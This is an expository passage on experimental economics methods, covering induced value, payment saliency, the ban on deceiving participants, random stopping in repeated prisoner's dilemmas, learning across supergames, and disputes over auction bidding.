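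Smith changed both the bidding and the number of periods from Chamberlin's experiment, so comparing their results cannot separate the effects of the two changes. In Smith's data, test 8 suggests that it matters who may bid, and test 6, where prices began at about half the predicted level, suggests that repetition matters.

Payment explains very little of the success, because the profits in these experiments were imaginary. Under Smith's later theory, people may enjoy making imaginary profits, and if they enjoy larger ones more, this motivates them in the same direction as money would. He warned that results obtained without real payment were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group and the difficulty of the task.

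Test 4 suggests when real money matters. Every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was also the predicted price, so selling at that price would earn them no profit. They held out for about 20 cents more, even after Smith reduced demand. He then repeated the market with real payments, including five cents for each trade. Prices reached equilibrium by the second period, and in the third every trade was at $3.10. Smith ran only one such repeat, and it added a small reward for trading as well as making the profits real. Still, without it the experiment would have looked like a failure of the theory, even though the problem may have been that the sellers had no reason to accept the predicted price.

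### Who should know the answer

In the market with four buyers and four sellers, the experimenter can calculate that a total gain of 9 is 90% of the maximum. Nobody could calculate this in a real market, because nobody can see all the values and costs. The experimenter needs to know the maximum to judge how well a set of trading rules works.

The players must not know the answer beforehand, or finding it would show very little. Economists think markets are remarkable because they can coordinate people who each know only their own circumstances. If everyone in the room knew the right price was between 6 and 7, a price of 6.50 might mean only that they had followed the instructions.

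Some eminent economists missed the point. In *Method in Experiment*, Smith (2002) recalls telling a Nobel prize-winning theorist about his experiments on public goods, which everyone in a group receives in the same amount. The experiments compared procedures for deciding how much of the good to provide. The theorist asked how Smith could know the best amount. Smith explained that he could calculate it because he had given each participant a payoff table. The theorist replied that Smith could then simply impose that amount and didn't need a procedure, which left Smith feeling "like an anthropologist on Mars".

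Friedrich Hayek, whose work on how markets use scattered knowledge Smith greatly admired, had made a similar remark. Hayek argued that competition is valuable because it discovers facts nobody knows in advance. He wrote that one might test this in an artificial situation where the observer already knew the facts, but that the experiment "would hardly be worth the expense". Smith thought Hayek's idea needed exactly such an experiment. The traders don't know what the observer knows, so if they find the right price, they have found it by trading.

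Smith compared markets in which traders knew only their own values or costs with markets in which everyone knew everything. Complete information was neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the competitive price, and prices converged more slowly when traders had it. A later study, *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, examined his conjecture in markets where the competitive price gave traders extremely unequal earnings. Complete information alone did not keep prices away from the competitive price, but market power, the ability of some traders to influence the price, consistently did. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether complete information hinders convergence, but it supports Hayek's view that traders can do without it.

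### How much a mistake should cost

In 1960 the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker reported experiments in which one buyer and one seller had to agree on a price and a quantity. Each had a table of their own profits for every combination. At some quantities, a different contract would have made both people better off. At the best quantity, which economists call Pareto optimal, no other contract could make both better off, and the price determined how they divided the profit.

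Many pairs agreed on quantities close to the best one but not exactly on it. Siegel and Fouraker noticed that in their first payoff tables a small error cost very little, so people might have thought the extra profit was not worth the trouble and risk of further bargaining. They therefore made new tables in which profits fell more steeply on either side of the best quantity, and agreements clustered much more closely around it.

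The size of the total payment would not have revealed this problem, because a player can earn a large sum and still have almost no reason to choose the predicted action over the one next to it. The amount that matters for a test of equilibrium is how much a player loses by choosing a different action. In Dresher and Flood's game, a player who cooperated in the last round instead of defecting lost at most a cent and a half.

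Siegel and Fouraker also kept the bargainers anonymous and varied what they knew. In some pairs each person saw only their own table, in others one person saw both tables, and in the rest both people did. Pairs with more information more often chose the best quantity, and more often chose a price that gave them equal profits. Privacy therefore discourages equal splits, but it also makes it harder for two people to find an outcome that is good for both. Imposing it makes self-interested, uncooperative behaviour more likely, and Smith acknowledged in 2002 that private information increases support for theories that predict such behaviour.

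### Money and utility

The utility function dropped out of Smith's calculation because the buyer was choosing between certain amounts of money, but it matters again when the outcome is uncertain. The customer who must choose without seeing the quality should buy if the chance *p* of good service is above one half. But if the payoffs are dollars and the customer's second dollar is worth only 60% as much as the first, the $2 from good service is worth only 1.6 times the $1 from not buying. The customer should then buy only when 1.6*p* is greater than 1, which requires a chance above 62.5%. An experimenter can therefore set the payments correctly and still predict the wrong choice.

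Mosteller and Nogee tried to measure how people value money. They showed a person a hand of poker dice. The person could refuse to play or could roll five dice, winning a stated sum for a better hand and losing 5 cents otherwise. Set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If someone with a probability *p* of winning has no preference between playing and refusing, then

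*p* × *u*(prize) − (1 − *p*) = 0, so *u*(prize) = (1 − *p*) / *p*

A prize just large enough to tempt someone to play with a one-in-three chance of winning therefore has a utility of 2. People sometimes chose differently when they saw the same gamble again, so Mosteller and Nogee borrowed an idea from Thurstone's work on sensation and used the frequency of each choice to find the point of indifference.

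The players were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Mosteller and Nogee estimated each person's utilities, then used them to predict choices between more complicated gambles. They concluded that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", but that their general direction was correct. Roth thinks many experimental economists would still agree.

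In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that causes more serious trouble. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Prizes and probabilities | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 for certain | 100 |
| B | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 | 139 |
| C | 100 with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89 | 11 |
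| D | 500 with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90 | 50 |

Asked to choose between A and B, many people take A. They give up 39 million on average for the sake of certainty, so they are clearly not maximising expected money. This alone is no problem for expected utility theory, since 500 million may be worth much less than five times as much as 100 million. But the preference for A has a consequence:

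1. *u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100) + 0.01*u*(0)
2. 0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0)
3. 0.11*u*(100) + 0.89*u*(0) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.90*u*(0)

Line 1 is the preference for A over B. Subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides gives line 2, and adding 0.89*u*(0) to both sides gives line 3, where the left side is the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Allais found that people commonly chose A and D, a pair of choices that no set of utilities can account for.

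Allais's choices were hypothetical, so Wallis and Friedman's objection applies fully to them. Later experimenters found the same pattern with real, much smaller payments. Hypothetical choices can therefore be a good guide to real ones, but experimenters had to use real payments to establish that they were in this case.

The result means that paying players in a game experiment does not give the experimenter complete control over their payoffs. When players must guess what others will do, or when the theory requires them to choose at random, the predictions depend on expected utility as well as on the equilibrium concept. Smith's market traders largely avoided this difficulty because they could see the price of a trade before accepting it.

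### Payoffs that players believe

Payment influences people only if they expect to receive it. If a player thinks there is a 50% chance that the experimenter will honour the payoff table, an action worth an extra $2 on paper is worth only about $1 to them, but working out the best move takes just as much effort. Doubt therefore weakens saliency and dominance even if the experimenter pays everyone in full.

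This is the main practical argument for the rule against deception, which most economics journals enforce strictly. The economist Uri Gneezy traces the rule's history in *Experimental methods* (2026). Siegel warned in 1964 that students were so used to hoaxes in psychology experiments that they might not believe a promise of payment. Smith followed him in avoiding deception, though he later said his real reason was that it is immoral. Economists in the early years also wanted to convince sceptical theorists that their tests were clean.

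Doubt can also change which game people think they are playing. In the dictator game, one person receives $10 and may give some of it to an anonymous stranger. A player who suspects that the stranger does not exist has no reason to be generous, so we can't infer selfishness if that player keeps the money. One study found that very strict anonymity, introduced to remove any concern for reputation, seemed to make players doubt that the stranger existed.

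The rule forbids false statements but lets experimenters withhold information, such as what hypothesis they are testing or what other groups are doing. Gneezy reports that experimental economists disagree about which true but misleading statements are acceptable. Sometimes a better design removes the need to mislead players. In one study, Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson simulated some of the opponents and told the players so. They had the players choose an action against both kinds of opponent, and paid them only for the real one.

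A researcher who deceives people may get a useful result, but the deception makes volunteers suspicious in other researchers' experiments. Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter tested this by deceiving some participants, telling them about it afterwards and inviting everyone back. The deceived participants were significantly less likely to return, and many of those who did behaved differently. A review by Andreas Ortmann and Ralph Hertwig also found that people who had experienced deception became suspicious, but it found little evidence that a laboratory's reputation for deception affected people who had not been deceived themselves.

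### Whether to loosen the rules

Gneezy thinks economists have become too attached to four of their rules: no deception, abstract instructions, induced values and payment according to performance. He would keep the strict ban on deception in physical laboratories, where researchers have built trust over many years. Online, the same people take part in both economics and psychology experiments, and they may not know which discipline is running a given study. Psychology experiments often use deception. He suggests that economists working online should still not lie but should tolerate some misleading omissions if the benefits justify them. He also mentions the possibility of an online platform with strict rules that all participants know about.

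The second proposal seems better for experiments that depend on a payoff table. If online participants are already suspicious, misleading them makes them more so, and part of the harm still falls on other researchers. Gneezy's argument is stronger where the players' trust matters less to the result.

Experimenters use abstract instructions to keep players from bringing in outside values. Smith advised against calling the commodity "wheat", for example, because people may have feelings about wheat. Gneezy replies that abstraction can also confuse people. He cites an experiment by Benjamin Enke and colleagues that used a well-known logic puzzle in which people must work out how to check whether a rule holds. About 20% solved it when it was about cards and colours, and about 60% when it was about the drinking age in a bar. Raising the reward from nothing to several months' salary made no significant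 difference. In this case clearer wording helped more than higher pay, because money cannot help people who do not understand the task.

But the effects of wording are hard to predict. Players cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called "The Community Game" than in the same game called "The Wall Street Game". In one environmental experiment, words such as "pollution" led people to pollute less. In another, people who played managers of power plants and traded pollution permits complied less with the rules than people who traded "coupons". Gneezy quotes the economist Charles Noussair, who argues for neutral wording because, if a theory doesn't include context, an experiment that adds it also tests the assumption that context has no effect.

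Gneezy objects to induced value because people arrive with their own motives, which payment may not override. Small payments can even reduce effort by suggesting that a task is unimportant, while very large ones can make people choke under pressure. If a researcher wants to measure fairness or generosity, inducing some other preference may remove the thing under study. This is a good reason not to use the method for every purpose, but it has less force against using it to test an equilibrium prediction, which follows only from particular payoffs. In such a test, strong motives among the players are a reason to design the payments more carefully, or to admit that the players were playing a different game from the one being tested.

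Gneezy himself gives the best-known evidence in favour of the old rules. In large replication projects, about 61% of economics experiments gave the same result when repeated, compared with 36% in psychology. He thinks stricter procedures probably explain the difference. They may well explain some of it, but the two fields also study different questions, and we can't tell from the comparison which of the four rules helped.

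## Letting the players gain experience

In several of Smith's markets, prices moved close to the prediction only after a few trading days. People also change their behaviour as they gain experience with an unfamiliar game, so a theory can look weak because the players have played it only once. Early experimenters studying the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, gave each person very little practice and found only modest support for the theory. Later experimenters let people play the whole repeated game many times and found much more support.

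### A game with no known last round

Nash had remarked that cooperation in Dresher and Flood's game could be an exact equilibrium if the game had no known end. No laboratory can run an endless game, but in 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced a substitute called random stopping, in which a random draw after each round determines whether there will be another. The probability that the game continues, called the continuation probability and written δ, is the same after every round and known to the players. Since no round is certain to be the last, backward induction has no final round to start from.

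A supergame is one complete run of such a game between the same players. It lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and ten if δ is 0.9. The next round happens with probability δ, so a payoff in that round is worth δ times its face value now, and a payoff in the round after that is worth δ² times. A player who wants the highest average earnings should therefore choose as if the game were endless and each round's payoffs counted δ times as much as the previous round's.

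The game theorist Reinhard Selten and his colleagues objected that players know an experiment can't go on forever. If players are certain that it will be over by next year, some round is the last possible one, and backward induction can start there. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) reply that players who reached that round would have no reason to think another one impossible. Dal Bó and Fréchette accept that a server might crash, so the players' estimate of δ may differ from the announced value. They therefore trust comparisons between games with different values of δ more than predictions that depend on its exact value.

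Players seem to understand random stopping fairly well. In a 2005 experiment, Pedro Dal Bó asked people how many rounds they expected. Their average guess was 1.96 when the right answer was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4. They also cooperated more under random stopping than in games with a fixed length and the same expected number of rounds, as the theory predicts. A later public-good study did not find higher contributions under random stopping, so the evidence is mixed.

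### Two thresholds for cooperation

To compare prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, economists rescale them so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Two numbers then describe the game. The gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates is *g*, and the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects is ℓ. These are one player's payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
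|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Player defects** | 1 + *g* | 0 |

Suppose the partner follows the strategy that Nash described in his comments on the 1950 experiment, which economists now call Grim: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

A player who defects at once gets 1 + *g* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, which we can rearrange as

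δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*)

Grim is the harshest possible punishment for defecting. If δ is below this threshold, steady cooperation can't be an equilibrium, whatever the players threaten.

The loss ℓ is missing from the condition because it assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. A real player may doubt that. Suppose there is an even chance that the partner follows Grim and an even chance that the partner always defects. A player who follows Grim earns 1/(1 − δ) with the first kind of partner and loses ℓ once with the second. A player who always defects earns 1 + *g* or 0. Following Grim is at least as good if

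½ × 1/(1 − δ) − ½ × ℓ ≥ ½ × (1 + *g*)

which gives

δ ≥ (*g* + ℓ)/(1 + *g* + ℓ)

Economists call cooperation risk dominant when this stricter condition holds. If *g* and ℓ are both 0.5, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/3 but is risk dominant only once δ reaches 1/2.

The same calculation works for any degree of doubt. If the player thinks the partner follows Grim with probability *p*, and δ is above the equilibrium threshold, cooperating pays when

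*p* ≥ ℓ / (δ/(1 − δ) + ℓ − *g*)

With *g* = ℓ = 0.5, a player needs to be 50% confident in the partner when δ is 0.5, but only about 6% confident when δ is 0.895.

### The same game after fifteen tries

Roth and Murnighan's 1978 game had *g* = ℓ = 0.5, and they set δ at 0.105, 0.5 and 0.895. Cooperation can't be an equilibrium at the lowest value, while at the highest a player should try cooperating even if they strongly doubt that the other player will. Yet the share of people who cooperated in the first round rose only from 19% to 36% between those values. Murnighan and Roth then used twelve payoff tables in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (1983), and people cooperated less often at 0.895 (29%) than at 0.5 (37%). Roth concluded in 1995 that "the results remain equivocal".

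In these studies each person played one supergame per condition. From 2005 on, experimenters had people play many supergames with the same payoffs and the same δ, usually changing partners after each one. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They estimated how first-round cooperation depended on *g*, ℓ and δ in the first, seventh and fifteenth supergames, then calculated the rates that these estimates imply for Roth and Murnighan's game:

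| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, observed | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Pooled data, first supergame | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Pooled data, seventh supergame | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Pooled data, fifteenth supergame | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Going from the lowest δ to the highest raises cooperation by about 17 percentage points in the original experiment and 14 in the first supergame of the newer ones. By the fifteenth supergame it raises cooperation by 61 points, so δ matters much more once players have gained experience.

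The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan told people that they faced a programmed opponent but not what strategy it used. They also gave a prize to the best player instead of paying everyone in proportion to their points, so players had some reason to focus on beating the others rather than on earning more points. Dal Bó and Fréchette think these differences may explain why people cooperated so much less in 1978 than in the first supergame of the newer studies. But the differences can't explain the change from the first supergame to the fifteenth, because both supergames come from the newer studies.

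The figures from the pooled data are estimates from a statistical model, not observed rates. None of the 15 papers used a δ of 0.105, and fewer than half of the participants played 15 or more supergames. About two thirds of the choices came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but they report that the main results hold without those papers.

### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran one of the largest of these experiments. Each of 266 New York University students played between 23 and 77 supergames, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The experiment combined two values of δ with three payoffs for mutual cooperation, and each student played under only one of the six combinations. The table orders the combinations by how confident a player must be in the partner for cooperation to be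 worthwhile, and gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round.

| δ | Points for mutual cooperation | Confidence needed | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Cooperation never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

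Results from the first supergame alone could have badly misled an experimenter. When mutual cooperation paid 40 points, fewer students cooperated at the higher δ (37%) than at the lower one (54%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Over all supergames, the order reversed, with 61% cooperation at the higher δ and 19% at the lower.

In the one combination where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% early in the sessions to under 6% late in them. Cooperation also fell, from 31% to 22%, where it was an equilibrium but required more than 50% confidence. Where it required less, it rose from 47% to 71%. But in three of these nine sessions, students cooperated less in the last supergame than in the first.

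So cooperation seems to last only where it can be an equilibrium, but it does not always last there. The pooled data show the same pattern and include more extreme cases. In one game, with *g* = 1, ℓ = 8 and δ = 0.75, cooperation is comfortably an equilibrium because δ is well above the threshold of 0.5. But a player needs 80% confidence in the partner, and by the seventh supergame hardly anyone cooperated. In another, with *g* = ℓ = 1/3 and δ = 0.875, a player needs only about 5% confidence, and most people cooperated.

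Cooperation does not strictly require an equilibrium that supports it. In the fifteenth supergame, 17% of people in the pooled data still cooperated when no equilibrium allowed it. The generosity people bring to the laboratory may be part of the reason. Anna Dreber and her colleagues found that people who gave more in a dictator game also cooperated more in repeated games, but only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

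The measure of confidence is less crude than it may seem, even though it considers only Grim and constant defection out of infinitely many strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that these two and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 games for which researchers had estimated strategies. Tit-for-tat earns the same as Grim against all three. For example, if the partner always defects, a player using either strategy loses ℓ once and then defects too.

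People also learned from what happened to them. If a partner had opened the previous supergame by cooperating, a player was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner. Players were also about six points more likely to cooperate with the next partner after a supergame of 15 rounds than after one of five, although the length of each supergame was drawn independently. Chance events early in a session can therefore push a group towards or away from cooperation, which may be why groups playing the same game ended up with different levels of cooperation.

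### When the players know the last round

With a fixed number of rounds, backward induction predicts defection from the start, so experience ought to make people defect earlier. Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that defection did begin earlier as people gained experience, but James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that it began later.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which most participants played 30 supergames. They found that people gradually adopt threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates up to some round, as long as the partner does, and then defects. In the new experiment, 60% of play fitted such a strategy in the first supergame and 85% in the last.

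This explains the disagreement. A player may intend to cooperate for four rounds and then defect, but at first often slip and defect sooner. As the slips disappear, the average round of first defection moves later, even though the player's intention is the same. But the best reply to a partner who will defect from round five is to defect from round four, so players slowly come to plan earlier defections. Which change shows up in the averages depends on the payoffs, the number of rounds and how long the experiment runs. In the new experiment's most favourable game, which had eight rounds and a small gain from defecting, the overall cooperation rate was 48% in the first supergame, 61% in the eighth and 52% in the thirtieth. A researcher who stopped after eight supergames would have concluded that experience increases cooperation.

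Embrey and colleagues also tested why people cooperate more in longer games. Many researchers had assumed that long inductions are simply too hard. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, while a player who follows Grim still risks being caught out only once. If the game has *H* rounds, the confidence needed to prefer Grim to constant defection is

*p* = ℓ / (*H* − 1 + ℓ − *g*)

They chose the payoffs so that an eight-round game with a large temptation to defect and a four-round game with a small one required the same confidence, about 41%. If the length of the induction were what mattered, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. In the first half of the sessions, 49% cooperated in the first round of each game. In the second half the rates were 57% and 45%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is decent support for the confidence measure,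 especially because the researchers fixed the comparison before they had the data, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of length.

The slow move towards earlier defection may take longer than any experiment can last. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant's choices and used it to simulate 1,000 supergames. In three of their four games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the game most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation was still high after very long experience and was falling only slightly. If the model is right, backward induction correctly predicts the direction of change in that game but is little help in predicting what anyone will observe.

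### When the players know their partner's strategy

Experience can teach people about their partners, the game itself, or both. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the need to learn about partners. They had 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, play 24 supergames against a computer program and told them that it followed Grim. Before each choice, the screen also showed what the program was about to do.

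The payoffs were 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, 120 for defecting on a cooperator and 15 for being defected on. That makes *g* equal to 1 and the threshold 0.5. The students played four supergames at each of six values of δ. They should have cooperated throughout the eight supergames in which δ was 0.67 or 0.7, and defected throughout the other 16.

The students responded strongly to δ. First-round cooperation rose from under 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, a much steeper rise than the pooled data imply for people playing each other. Doubt about the partner therefore seems to weaken the response to δ. But only two of the 100 students made the best choice every time. A later version of *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) added a sample of online workers and a second group of students who faced higher values of δ. In each of the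 three samples, between 1% and 3% of people made the best choice every time.

The students' earnings are a fairer measure than whether they played perfectly. The optimal strategy would have earned 4,050 points, and always cooperating or always defecting would have earned 3,600. The average student earned 3,835, gaining roughly half of the 450 extra points available for paying attention to δ.

With practice, the students made one kind of mistake less often and another more often. About half of them cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which can't help against a program that never cooperates again after a defection. This became rarer with experience but did not disappear. Students also started by cooperating and then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last. The guess is pointless because the chance of another round never changes, but Duffy and colleagues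 found that students did this more often as they gained experience.

The payoffs may explain this. Suppose δ is 0.7 and a student who has been cooperating now defects. From then on, the student earns 190 points on average, 60 fewer than by cooperating. But there is a 30% chance that the game ends at once, leaving the student 45 points better off, and a 21% chance that it lasts exactly one more round, in which case the student breaks even. Defecting therefore leaves the student worse off only about half the time. Twenty-four supergames, with no more than four at any one δ in the original experiment, may be too few to learn from such mixed results.

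### Equilibrium as the end point of learning

Players often can't work out by reasoning alone what the others will do, especially in a game with several equilibria. Many economists therefore defend equilibrium as the result of learning. People who play a game repeatedly against members of the same group find out how others usually behave and drop strategies that do badly. If behaviour settles down and people have learned correctly what to expect, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so the outcome is an equilibrium.

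This argument does not establish that behaviour will settle, how long that will take or which equilibrium will result. People may also never learn what they need to know. For example, someone who opens every supergame by defecting never sees how a partner would have answered cooperation. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied repeated games in which chance sometimes altered the players' intended moves, and found that people still used such varied strategies that they could not have fully learned how others played. The result can also depend on what kind of player is learning. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave people and simple learning algorithms the same games, and the algorithms mostly cooperated less.

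Someone who defends equilibrium in this way makes no prediction about the first supergame, so a failure there does not count against the theory. To test it, the experimenter has to keep the game the same, let players see the results and match them with new partners, as Kalisch and his colleagues advised. Behaviour at the end of the session is the fairest test, but the experimenter should also report how behaviour changed along the way, because a final cooperation rate of 50% could have been steady for 20 supergames or could still be falling.

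First attempts are still the right thing to measure when the theory is meant for situations people meet only once, such as a rare negotiation. Players then have no chance to learn from repetition, so the theorist needs some other reason to expect equilibrium. When the theorist does rely on learning, it helps to decide before the experiment how much practice is enough. Otherwise a supporter can always answer a bad result by asking for more rounds, and a critic can stop the experiment while the theory still looks wrong.

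## Judging what a result shows about the theory

When a theory does badly in an experiment, its supporters can ask for more rounds, or say that the payments were too small, that the players were only students or that the instructions were confusing. Sometimes they are right. A success can also mislead, because people may do what a theory predicts for some other reason.

### Blaming the theory or the test

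Game theory doesn't specify how many dollars are enough to make people think, or how to word the instructions. The experimenter has to decide, and each decision adds an auxiliary assumption, which is anything beyond the theory that must hold for the experiment to test it. Smith sets out the logic. Let *H* be the hypothesis taken from the theory, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ the auxiliary assumptions and *C* the predicted behaviour. Then

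*H* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ together imply *C*

If the players do something other than *C*, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but the result doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

Smith gives an example from physics. Early in the twentieth century Walter Kaufmann, an accomplished experimenter, published measurements of electrons that disagreed with Einstein's new special theory of relativity. Einstein accepted that the deviations were systematic and well beyond the experiment's known margin of error, but he wanted more varied observations before deciding whether the theory was wrong or the experiment had an unnoticed fault. Another physicist, Alfred Bucherer, then found a problem with the experiment and obtained results that supported Einstein. If Bucherer's results had also contradicted the theory, Einstein could again have asked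 for more observations.

Economists face the same difficulty when someone blames a result on small payments. Suppose players do not choose the equilibrium, and a theorist says the payments were too small. The experimenter then multiplies them by ten. If the players still do not choose the equilibrium, the theorist can ask for a hundred times as much and keep raising the amount, so no result counts against the theory. If they do choose it, the experimenter has learned how much money it takes, which the theory did not predict. Smith calls it "something of a minor scandal" that economists make this complaint when their own models predict the same choice at every level of payment.

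Smith says that in practice experimenters rarely give up a theory after one failure. They look for a flaw in the test and run another experiment, for example with higher rewards or a simpler task. He thinks this is better than the official rule that a failed prediction refutes a theory, because it builds up knowledge of which procedures matter. He advises experimenters to follow a success with harder tests until the theory fails, so that they find its limits. He also advises theorists to try to bring the disputed assumption into the theory, for instance by modelling the mental effort of finding the best action, so that the theory predicts how much payment is enough.

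Smith and Kevin McCabe tested the complaint that students are too unsophisticated by having undergraduates, graduate students and economics professors play a game of trust. The professors chose the equilibrium more often, so sophistication did bring behaviour closer to the theory in this case. But the professors also earned less, because the students more often took the risk of cooperating.

Changing an experiment to meet one assumption can also violate another. Giving people ten rounds of practice, with a new partner each time, requires about 20 people in the room. In one trust experiment, people in groups of 24 trusted each other less than people in groups of 12, so a change that seems to come from practice might come from group size.

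Sometimes the experimenter can measure how much of the result a suspected flaw explains. *Experiments* (Niederle, 2025) describes how James Andreoni did this in 1995. Five people each received 60 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which paid every member half a point for each point in it. For each point contributed, the contributor therefore lost half a point and the other four members gained two points between them. People who care only about their own earnings should contribute nothing, yet players usually contribute something, out of either kindness or confusion. Andreoni had other people play the same game for fixed prizes based on their rank in points. Contributing could then only lower a player's rank and could not increase the total prize money. People still contributed, though less than in the ordinary game, so confusion explained some of the apparent generosity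 but not all of it.

Looking for flaws in an experiment merely protects the theory when the supposed flaw has no consequences that anyone could check. Smith could check whether imaginary profits explained the high prices in his fourth market, and real payments did bring prices down. In ultimatum bargaining, one person proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Experimenters have varied the stakes, the country, and the players' experience and anonymity without reliably producing the predicted outcome. After so many attempts, doubting the theory is more reasonable than suspecting yet another flaw.

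If researchers look for flaws in an experiment only when a theory they like has failed, they will correct the errors that count against the theory and leave the errors that favour it. The published record will then make the theory look better than it is, even if every correction was justified.

### What the mistake cost

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose four people are bidding. Each knows what the object is worth to them, and knows that each rival's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. Anyone who bids their full value makes no profit even if they win. A lower bid makes winning more profitable but less likely.

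In equilibrium, people who care only about their average earnings bid three quarters of their value. To check this, suppose the three rivals do so. None of them will bid more than $7.50, and a bid of *b* beats any one of them with probability *b*/7.5. A bidder with value *v* can therefore expect to earn

(*v* − *b*) × (*b*/7.5)³

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3(*v* − *b*) = *b*, so the best bid is ¾*v*. A bidder with a value of $8 should bid $6. The table gives the cost of other bids.

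| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit from winning | Expected earnings | Loss from not bidding $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 30% | $3.00 | $0.89 | $0.14 |
| $5.50 | 39% | $2.50 | $0.99 | $0.04 |
| $6.00 | 51% | $2.00 | $1.02 | none |
| $6.50 | 65% | $1.50 | $0.98 | $0.05 |
| $7.00 | 81% | $1.00 | $0.81 | $0.21 |

In laboratory auctions, people persistently bid more than this equilibrium predicts. Experimenters had compared people's bids with the predicted bids. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that this was the wrong measure and that it would be more natural to look at how much money people lost by bidding differently. In the example, a bid of $6.50 is 50 cents too high but costs the bidder only about 5 cents of an expected $1.02. Harrison concluded that the evidence was not significant enough to reject the simple equilibrium models.

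The experimenters Harrison criticised defended their work in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1992), a comment with the same title as his article. They pointed out that he had reported only median losses. The median bid has very little chance of winning, so changing it hardly affects expected earnings. For example, a bidder with a value of $5 expects to earn less than 16 cents even with the best bid, and the average loss from bidding at random between zero and $5 would be about 8 cents. Daniel Friedman made the same objection, arguing that under Harrison's method even completely random bidding would count as a negligible error.

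Cox and colleagues also calculated that in one series of their experiments, bidders would have earned $48.42 per experiment on average by bidding as predicted, but actually earned $22.48. This difference probably overstates what any one person could have gained. Suppose all four bidders in the example bid 81.25% of their values instead of 75%, so that someone with a value of $8 bids $6.50. Each bidder's average earnings fall from 50 cents to 37.5 cents per auction. But because the others would still be bidding high, a bidder who went back to 75% alone would regain only about 2 cents, which is the relevant amount for a test of equilibrium.

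Their best evidence came from raising the payments. If people bid too high because it costs them almost nothing, they should bid closer to the prediction when it costs more. Some experiments multiplied the winner's profit by as much as 20, which would turn the 5-cent loss into almost a dollar, but bids did not come down and, if anything, rose slightly. Low cost also doesn't easily explain why people bid too high rather than too low. In the table, bidding 50 cents too low costs slightly less than bidding 50 cents too high, so careless bidders should bid too low at least as often as too high.

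Harrison's measure is still useful for spotting weak tests, such as those using Siegel and Fouraker's first payoff tables. But a mistake that costs the bidder little may matter a lot to the seller, or to an economist advising the seller. The highest of the four values is $8 on average, so bids of 81.25% of value earn the seller an average of $6.50 instead of $6.00.

### Accuracy and precision

Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, distinguishes two faults a theory can have, both of which bear on this dispute. He treats a prediction as a set of possible outcomes with probabilities attached, like a forecast of the chance of rain. A theory is inaccurate if the real probabilities are different, and imprecise if its predictions are too widely spread to be much use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is accurate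 but too imprecise to help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

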